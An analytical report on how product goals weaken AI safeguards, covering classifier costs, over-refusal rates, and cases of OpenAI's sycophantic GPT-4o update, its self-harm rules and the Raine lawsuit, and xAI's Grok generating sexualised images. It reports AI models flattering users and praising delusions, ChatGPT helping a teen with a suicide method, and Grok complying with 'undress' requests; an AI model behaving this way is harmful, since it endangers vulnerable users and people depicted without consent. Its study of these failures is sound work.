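# When product requirements override safeguards in deployed AI, and how firms resolve the conflict

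## What is a safeguard on an AI product, and what does it cost?

A safeguard on an AI product is any measure that prevents or limits harm from it, such as a filter, a behaviour rule, a warning, a monitor or a human check. Companies build safeguards into chatbots, coding assistants, image generators and driver-assistance systems. The same companies set product requirements, which are goals for speed, running cost, ease of use, growth or release date that a product team must meet. Safeguards often conflict with these requirements because almost every safeguard makes a product slower, more expensive, more irritating or later to release. A product veto is a decision to weaken, remove or never ship a safeguard because of a product requirement. Some product vetoes are reckless, but others are sensible because certain safeguards block far more harmless use than harm. Telling them apart takes some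 knowledge of how safeguards work and how they affect the product.

### From request to answer

A company adds a chatbot's first safeguard during training, when it teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the rules of behaviour it trains its models towards in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can change the defaults, such as tone, but cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb.

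Safety training adds no separate step when the model answers, so it adds little latency (time spent waiting for a response), but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new family of models, shows this tradeoff in biology. The flagship model, Sol, avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7% for its predecessor, while its share of safe answers to the most severe biology questions fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. The drop is small, and the tradeoff isn't inevitable. OpenAI reported that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, made fewer needless refusals and also handled harmful requests more safely.

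The request then goes to a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, runs classifiers on every request to its powerful Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers also check stored memory, search results and files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

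Running a second system alongside the first costs money. The usual measure is compute overhead, the extra computing a safeguard needs as a percentage of what the unprotected model needs; for one system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) it was 23.7%. Classifiers can also add latency, and where they add it matters. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers, gives a formula:

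total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing each token (a word or part of one) as the model produces it. If the first token takes half a second and 500 more follow at 20 milliseconds each, the whole answer takes 10.5 seconds. A 0.2-second check on the request adds about 2% to that total but 40% to the wait before anything appears, which is the wait people notice. Microsoft tells developers that content filtering brings more safety "but also latency", and that switching the filters off "might be worth exploring" for some lower-risk uses.

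Another classifier can check the answer as it streams. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon Web Services, describes two settings for developers. In the default, the system holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned. In the faster setting, the system sends each chunk immediately and scans in the background, so a user may read some harmful text before the rest is cut off. OpenAI's design for GPT-5.6 Sol falls between the two. A classifier monitors the model's internal activity, and if the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream for a second check, which most users never have to wait for.

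When a classifier flags a request, the product can refuse it or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback for many flagged Fable requests and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. A fallback makes a false positive (a harmless request that a safeguard flags) less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer, but the product is still worse for some customers. Anthropic calls these classifiers "intentionally broad", warns security workers to expect high fallback rates, and does not recommend Fable for professional biology research, which gives people in those fields a reason to try a competitor.

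Products that act for the user, by running commands or filling in forms, can ask for confirmation first as a safeguard. These prompts add clicks, interrupt users and break their concentration. They also become less effective when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the company had a dangerous command slipped into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of them stopped it, compared with 89% for an automated check. That gap is very large, even considering that the testers were not working on their own code and so had less to lose than real users, and that Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing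 the prompts.

Human review usually comes last. OpenAI may send accounts that reach set risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes many interactions together, because some misuse, such as an influence campaign, is visible only in aggregate. Reviewers can warn or ban an account, but they cannot take back an answer the model has already given, and their time is expensive.

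Firms must build and test all of this before launch, so safeguards also delay release. A firm can shorten the delay by accepting other drawbacks, such as more false positives. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

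### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a classifier with a low error rate can block mostly harmless exchanges when harmful ones are rare. If a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95 of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest, it blocks about 10,095 exchanges a day. About 99% of those are harmless.

The cause is the rarity of harm. If h is the harmful share of all exchanges, c the share of harm that the classifier catches and f its false positive rate, then

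share of blocks that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

When h is one in 100,000, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 for even half the blocks to be correct.

A catch rate of 95% is close to the best that companies report. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI measured 94.8% for its biology monitoring and 81.6% for cybersecurity. Classifiers that any developer can download do worse on broad tests. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because the test included harms they weren't designed to detect. A false positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic. A research classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged a little over 1% of harmless prompts on average, and between 2.9% and 6.1% in one of the seven test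 sets.

Harm may be more common than in the example, depending on what counts as harm. OpenAI estimated that of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 would break its harassment policy and about 70 would break its rules on sexual content. The table applies a 95% catch rate to those frequencies.

| Harmful exchanges per 10 million | Caught | Harmless blocked at a 0.1% false positive rate | Harmless blocked at a 1% rate |
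|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the example) | 95 | 10,000 (99% of blocks) | 100,000 (99.9%) |
| 860 (harassment) | 817 | 9,999 (92%) | 99,991 (99%) |
| 7,000 (sexual content) | 6,650 | 9,993 (60%) | 99,930 (94%) |

Real data show the same effect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a test of AI models on randomly chosen posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. One model, Gemma 3, flagged 28.1% of the posts under one set of instructions and 55.1% under another. Even if it caught every post the humans flagged, more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%, so the share of posts flagged depends heavily on the model.

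A safeguard may be worth having even if a high share of what it blocks is harmless. In the example, the classifier lets through 999 of every 1,000 harmless exchanges, and the 95 harmful ones it stops could be rude jokes or steps towards a biological weapon. Companies make this judgement when they set a classifier's threshold, the level of suspicion at which it blocks. A lower threshold catches more harm but produces more false positives. For biology, Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign.

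### What a product team can see

The 10,000 people whose harmless requests the classifier blocked know that something went wrong. Some rephrase, some complain and some leave. Anthropic's help page invites them to send feedback, which the company uses to narrow its filters. No one sends feedback about an attack that the classifier prevented. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes the same difficulty in process improvement. The five harmful exchanges that the classifier misses may well become known, perhaps through a news story, and then they count against the safeguard.

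Standard product tests make the imbalance worse. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they behave. A common measure is daily active users, the number of different people who use the product on a given day. Suppose the team behind the imaginary chatbot switches the classifier off for 1% of traffic for a week. That group produces 700,000 exchanges. About 700 harmless requests that the classifier would have blocked now get answers, and some of the users who sent them come back more often. About seven harmful requests get answers too, but the classifier that would have labelled them is off. Even if the team looked for them, it would be comparing seven events with none or one in the other group, and the test would end long before slow harms appeared.

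Companies can correct for some of this. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new answers to past conversations and used automated labelling to estimate how often it would break the rules. This method estimates the frequency of bad answers but not of the injuries that result from them. The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", a promise that makes sense only if people can use a product more without benefiting more.

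The main check before release is the launch gate, a review that a product or model must pass. Its reviewers are responsible for weighing harms that don't show up in usage figures. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company then decides. Where reviewers only advise, an override is possible, meaning that someone senior can decide to release despite a failed or disputed launch gate.

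### The forms of a product veto

A product veto is hardest to detect when a company leaves out a safeguard that a team proposed or built, because users never see the product with it. Anthropic might have left out the first prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers. In two months of trying, 183 people found no single method that defeated it in every case, but it refused so many harmless queries and used so much computing that the company doubted it was practical to deploy. Anthropic instead built a version that used less computing. Removing a safeguard after release is easier to detect, because users and outside testers can compare the product before and after.

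Loosening a threshold is subtler, because the classifier still runs and the company can truthfully say so, but more harm gets past it. A company can also replace a safeguard with a less burdensome one, for instance by swapping a scan that holds back the text for one that runs in the background. Or it can shorten the pre-launch review from weeks to days. Every safeguard may then still be in place, but nobody knows how well they work.

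Some changes that look like product vetoes are not. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on more detailed rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally fires on harmful requests and on research with dangerous uses. If so, the safeguard became more accurate and not much weaker. The automated check in Claude Code replaced a human one and, by Anthropic's figures, stops more than the human check did. Calling a decision a product veto requires evidence that a safeguard became weaker or never shipped, and that a product requirement was the reason. Outsiders can sometimes establish the first by testing the product, but evidence of the reason is usually in meetings and messages they never see.

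### Four grades of evidence

The strongest evidence is an admission by the company. A company has little motive to invent facts that embarrass it, though it chooses the wording and may leave out why it acted. Findings from official investigations rank next. Investigators can often demand documents and question staff, but their remit may be limited to whether a product was defective, and not extend to who decided to leave a safeguard out.

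Reports based on documents or insiders, mostly by journalists, rank third in reliability. A memo written at the time is more reliable than a recollection, and former employees may have grievances as well as knowledge. Allegations in lawsuits rank last because they give one side's account before a court has tested it. Some complaints quote internal messages, which deserve more trust than the lawyers' account of events.

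Claims within a single case can have different grades. For example, a company may admit that it switched off a safeguard, while the claim that it did so to raise daily active users comes only from a lawsuit.

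## What part did usage goals play in ChatGPT's flattery and its rules on suicide?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, in which a model flatters and agrees with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI has admitted that it released the update despite doubts among its testers, and it has explained why, so this is one of the best-documented cases of product requirements overriding a safeguard. OpenAI's reasons for rewriting ChatGPT's suicide rules in 2024 and 2025 are less well documented. The rules are public, but the claim that OpenAI changed them to keep people chatting comes from a lawsuit.

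### How OpenAI came to release HH

ChatGPT's product team began tracking usage closely in early 2023, when Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement company. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

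For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and tried those on users in A/B tests. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going, and its praise was excessive. Three employees said the team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem.

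OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives broadly the same account but describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed flattery on Slack but the formal test results didn't mention it. The difference matters because it is easier to excuse overruling vague unease than a specific warning about flattery.

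The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process did not include a test for it, although work on one was under way. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and public test sets existed too, as four former US government technologists pointed out in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The people deciding therefore had good scores on everything they measured, approval from test users, and an objection that nobody could quantify. They released HH, in OpenAI's words, "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision the company described a week later as "the wrong call".

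Users noticed the flattery immediately. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More worryingly, when a user reported giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

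The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. Since March, he and other leaders had also been getting strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stayed with GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company told users they now had a version with "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH. The return to GG drew much less attention than the release of HH but may have mattered more, because HH lasted less than a week and GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people a day.

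### How thumbs-up ratings weakened a safeguard

HH was more sycophantic because of a change in how OpenAI trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses several signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. With only two signals, the arithmetic would be:

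total reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user approval

Here w is the weight on approval, and 1 − w is the weight on the primary signal. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, while flattery scores 0.5 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) When w is 0.2, criticism earns 0.72 and flattery 0.58, so training favours criticism. When w is 0.4, criticism earns 0.64 and flattery 0.66, so training favours flattery. The two are equal when w is 0.375. If w starts at zero and two separate changes each add 0.2, each change looks harmless when engineers test it alone, but together they make training favour flattery.

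OpenAI says the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial individually. It believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, so that this safeguard stopped working without anyone switching it off.

Approval ratings tend to reward flattery because people often like it. The Georgetown brief cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions. Models trained to predict human preferences often scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a more accurate one.

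OpenAI had also been using such data before April. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to the passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. This account is second-hand, but it fits Altman's remark that the trouble began before HH.

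OpenAI seems to have weakened the reward signal by accident, and no published account contradicts the company on that. But it chose to release HH despite the testers' doubts. OpenAI admits that users' reactions decided the matter, and it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. The four employees made the more specific claim that part of HH's appeal was that users returned to it daily at a higher rate.

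### Why an A/B test favours the product

As with the imaginary chatbot, an A/B test gives far more evidence about usage than about rare harm, and a standard calculation shows how much more. Suppose that each group has 100,000 users. On the old version 50% of them return on a given day, and on the new version 51% do. Analysts compare the gap with the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

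z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, p is their average, and n is the number of users in each group. By convention, a z above about 2 counts as a real effect. Here z is 0.01 / 0.00224, or about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the result is a clear win for the product team.

Now suppose that the new version also makes a serious harm 20% more common, and that this harm normally affects 0.07% of users. The old version's group has 70 cases and the new version's has 84, which gives a z of about 1.1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one test out of four, so the 14 extra cases look like noise.

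| What the test measures | Old version | New version | z | Users per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return that day | 50,000 | 51,000 | 4.5 | about 39,000 |
| Users who suffer the harm | 70 | 84 | 1.1 | about 616,000 |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. For that many people, a 20% rise on 0.07% means 112,000 more cases.

The 0.07% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, based on a sample of conversations after August 2025. The 20% rise is hypothetical, and nobody has measured how HH affected the share of users showing these signs. OpenAI could not have measured this in spring 2025, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not signs of psychological distress.

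A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a test with 616,000 users in each group, but that would expose more people to the harm just to measure it. Testing before release is safer and needs a much smaller sample. Engineers can write prompts that tempt a model to flatter, so that the fault appears in a large share of answers rather than a tiny share of users. If sycophantic answers rose from 30% to 36% on such prompts, about 1,000 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect the increase, which is why the missing evaluation mattered so much.

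Counting returning users as a success has another problem. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and surveyed more than 4,000 others. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or unwell people may use chatbots more. But some of the extra daily visits counted as successes in an A/B test may come from people who are getting worse.

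Some OpenAI staff foresaw these problems. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the company's technology handled questions about suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks.

### The rules on self-harm from 2022 to 2025

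Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to GPT-4o about it. HH came out two weeks later, so it played no part in his death. His parents later sued OpenAI, and their case depends partly on three versions of the company's written rules. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents in October 2025, reproduces passages from the 2022 and 2024 versions. The third is OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec.

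| Rules | Requests for self-harm content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | No separate rule in the passage quoted |
| May 2024 Model Spec | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources; "should not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 Model Spec | The same ban, as a rule that no user or developer can override | Similar, with more detail on empathy; "should never change or quit the conversation" |

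The 2022 rule covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers describe, because someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not obviously asking for such content.

OpenAI may also have changed its practice well before it changed the document. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, the May 2024 text mostly described what ChatGPT had already been doing for a year. OpenAI published that account on the day the Raines first sued, so it had a strong reason to present itself well, although the family made its allegations about the rule changes only two months later.

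Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, argues that the 2024 rules contradicted each other by telling the model both to keep the conversation going and not to enable self-harm. In the February 2025 document, the ban on enabling self-harm is a hard rule and staying in the conversation is only a default, so the ban takes precedence in any conflict. In one of the document's examples, a user asks for painless methods of suicide, and the approved reply is to decline, express concern and give the number of a crisis line. But OpenAI acknowledged in the document that its models did "not yet fully reflect" it.

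The lawyers' claim about the February 2025 revision is weaker. *News Alert* (2025), their summary for the press, states that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban to an instruction to take care. The published text contradicts this. Self-harm is missing from the list of disallowed content, but the full ban appears in another section, "Take extra care in risky situations". *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), a TIME article, also notes that the ban stayed. It describes the list as new, whereas the lawyers accuse OpenAI of removing self-harm from it. The larger change came between 2022 and 2024, when OpenAI replaced a flat refusal with a rule about staying in the conversation.

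### What the family alleges about the motive

The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI came to see refusals as interruptions that shortened people's time on the platform, and rewrote its rules to prolong conversations. As evidence, they note that the new rules appeared five days before GPT-4o launched. Edelson told TIME that the change was an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement", made while OpenAI was also cutting the model's testing from months to a week. The lawyers also cite Adam's use, which rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 a day in April, while the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

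None of this establishes a motive. In the passages on the rule changes, Edelson PC quote OpenAI's published documents and Adam's chats, but no internal message explaining why the rules changed. A company about to launch a major product might publish new rules that week for ordinary reasons. Adam's growing use of ChatGPT is also weak evidence of the rules' effect. The instruction not to quit the conversation was already in place when he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, so restating it in February is unlikely to explain the rise. OpenAI also updated the model during those months, which may have affected his use.

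The lawyers' evidence about how ChatGPT behaved is much stronger. ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his family and gave him technical help with a suicide method, which the written ban plainly forbade. OpenAI has conceded that its safety training can "degrade" in long conversations. The lawyers also cite GPT-5's system card, published in August 2025. In its tests of how models handle requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in longer exchanges. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways too. Still, whatever OpenAI's reason for the rule against ever quitting the conversation, the rule kept people like Adam in long conversations, where the ban was least reliable.

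OpenAI's reply focuses on the chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objects that the original complaint quoted them selectively and says it has given the court the transcripts under seal. Its formal answer says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). That is a significant point in OpenAI's favour, but Adam had thousands of chats, so many other answers could still have been dangerous.

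OpenAI did not respond to TIME about the motive. It had said in August that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. Its spokesperson told the Times that it does watch whether people return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. The two statements are compatible, since someone can return daily for a minute. But the product team did have a usage goal, and it is unproven whether that goal influenced the self-harm rules.

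### The case for staying in the conversation

A company could have reasons unrelated to usage for dropping flat refusals to discuss suicide. A chatbot that replies "I can't answer that" to someone who says they want to die offers no sympathy, no phone number and no encouragement to tell anyone else. Crisis-line counsellors, by contrast, listen, keep the person talking and try to find out how great the danger is. The February 2025 Model Spec follows this reasoning. It marks changing the subject as a violation, along with a curt reply that says the model is not a therapist and gives a hotline number.

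At least one clinician's judgement of ChatGPT supports that approach. Nina Vasan directs a Stanford laboratory that worked with the child-safety group Common Sense Media to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. She praised GPT-5 for giving specific advice based on a user's symptoms where another system might only have recommended a hotline. As the Raines' lawyers read the 2022 rule, ChatGPT could not have given such advice or recommended a hotline.

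But a counsellor can do things that ChatGPT could not. Vasan also found that GPT-5 failed to pick up harmful patterns over longer conversations, and spotting such patterns is a large part of a counsellor's job. Counsellors can send help, whereas OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that it is unclear whether chatbots provide treatment, advice or companionship, and that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions". The clinical argument therefore justifies listening while steering the person towards human help, but not a conversation that may never end. The 2022 rule was bad for people in distress, and the kinder rule that replaced it included no reliable way to pass them on to a person when the danger grew.

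### A safer model and a "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Vasan's team and the MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study also judged GPT-5 safer, but the laboratory found that it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots badly.

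Many users disliked GPT-5, saying that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. According to Platformer, its launch and the sudden removal of GPT-4o set off the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within about a week, the company had brought the older models back.

In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to the company's Slack.

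The 5% goal is not evidence that OpenAI then weakened a safeguard to reach it. That month Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". A friendlier ChatGPT could in principle be just as safe, because it can have a warmer tone without agreeing with a user's delusions. The danger is that training guided by user approval tends to increase both warmth and such agreement, as it did in April.

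The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. The same kind of data had helped make HH flatter users, though by December OpenAI had promised to test every release for sycophancy. ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

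OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from its remaining fans. Staff had once credited the model with large jumps in daily active users. By the time it was removed, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026), so removing it had little effect on usage. The company gave declining traffic as its reason. The Decoder, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported a second reason. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

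OpenAI now looks for much of what it could not detect in April 2025. It said after the rollback that behaviour problems such as sycophancy could block a launch, and it began searching conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm. It introduced parental controls in September 2025. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, where GPT-4o had done badly. It also describes a planned feature that would let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. This would provide some of the human help that the 2024 rules lacked.

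*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which had helped to find GPT-5 safer a year earlier, gave the teenage version of ChatGPT that rating in October 2026 after it failed in five key areas. The same month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it used sycophancy to increase engagement, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). In June, 42 state attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI's records on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records may provide better evidence about OpenAI's motive, and might include the internal discussions that the Raines' lawyers have not been able to quote.

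## Did companies relax limits on sexual content and AI companions to gain users?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI both loosened their limits on sexual content and on companions (chatbots that play a friend or lover) while their leaders were pressing staff to make the products more popular. There is more evidence about their reasons than about why OpenAI rewrote its self-harm rules, since nobody outside OpenAI has published a message explaining that change. A third company, Replika, removed erotic role-play in early 2023 and restored it for many users weeks later.

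### How xAI loosened Grok

In spring 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, was dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings. After leaving his government post in May, Musk spent much of his time at xAI and kept raising a new measure in meetings, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Unlike daily active users, it rises when each person stays longer. Two people described the measure to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026.

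Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contains xAI's instructions to its companions. xAI instructed Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". It instructed other companions to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now" and to add a question or a story "if the convo stalls". These instructions show that holding people's attention was a written design goal, at least for the companions. They are the best evidence in the Grok case because someone at xAI wrote them for the product, so they don't depend on a former employee's memory.

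xAI also changed what it taught Grok. Hundreds of "AI tutors" label the chatbot's output so that later versions improve. The company had originally advised several teams to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to make it, according to three people. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. One of the Post's sources, who worked on the image generator, often saw requests to "undress" someone from that spring onwards and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one person's impression and nobody has checked it against logs. The change of direction itself is better documented, since the Post has a copy of a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept work with sexual and disturbing content. Staff received it weeks before Musk left government, so the loosening had begun before he was at the office every day.

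For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, according to two people, while rivals had dozens. At X, the social network that Musk also owns, safety staff repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Some of them struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. They also knew that X's existing safeguard would not work, because it caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, and a newly edited photo would not be in the database.

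Outsiders had also raised concerns. In June a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. In August a group of non-profits asked US authorities to investigate Grok's "Spicy" image mode (Consumer Federation of America, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"*, 2025). A source told CNN's Gold that at a meeting late in the year Musk was "really unhappy" about the restrictions on the image generator (*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*). Around the same time, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

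### The December launch

On 29 December 2025, X released a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok. Anyone could tag the chatbot under a stranger's picture and ask it to show the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to The Independent.

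The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced and used AI to help label them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised. With a sample that large, chance could move the percentage by less than one point. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it implies only about 100 such images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and a person or software also had to judge age from appearance.

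The centre is a longtime critic of Musk, as Dodds notes in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, but a separate count supports its findings. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, which made up 41% of posts. The centre found almost two million images in the same category, so the two results are closer than their totals suggest. Not all the images were made without consent. CNN cited Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, as saying that the trend may have begun with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves, and that users almost immediately started requesting such pictures of women who had never agreed.

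xAI's own policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The company had the rule and lacked a safeguard that enforced it. Such safeguards exist, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold. A system can scan a photo for a child and make the model more cautious, at the usual price in latency, computing and false positives. Nobody has reported that xAI considered such a scan and turned it down because of that price.

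US law has no exception for research, so a company that tests whether its model will produce illegal images of children risks prosecution, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS. That risk might excuse some gaps in testing for child imagery, but it doesn't apply to testing whether Grok would digitally undress an adult woman, which xAI could have done quickly.

### Musk's answers, and what happened to Grok's popularity

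Musk first responded on 3 January, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. Later that month he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might occasionally bypass those refusals. xAI sent journalists an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

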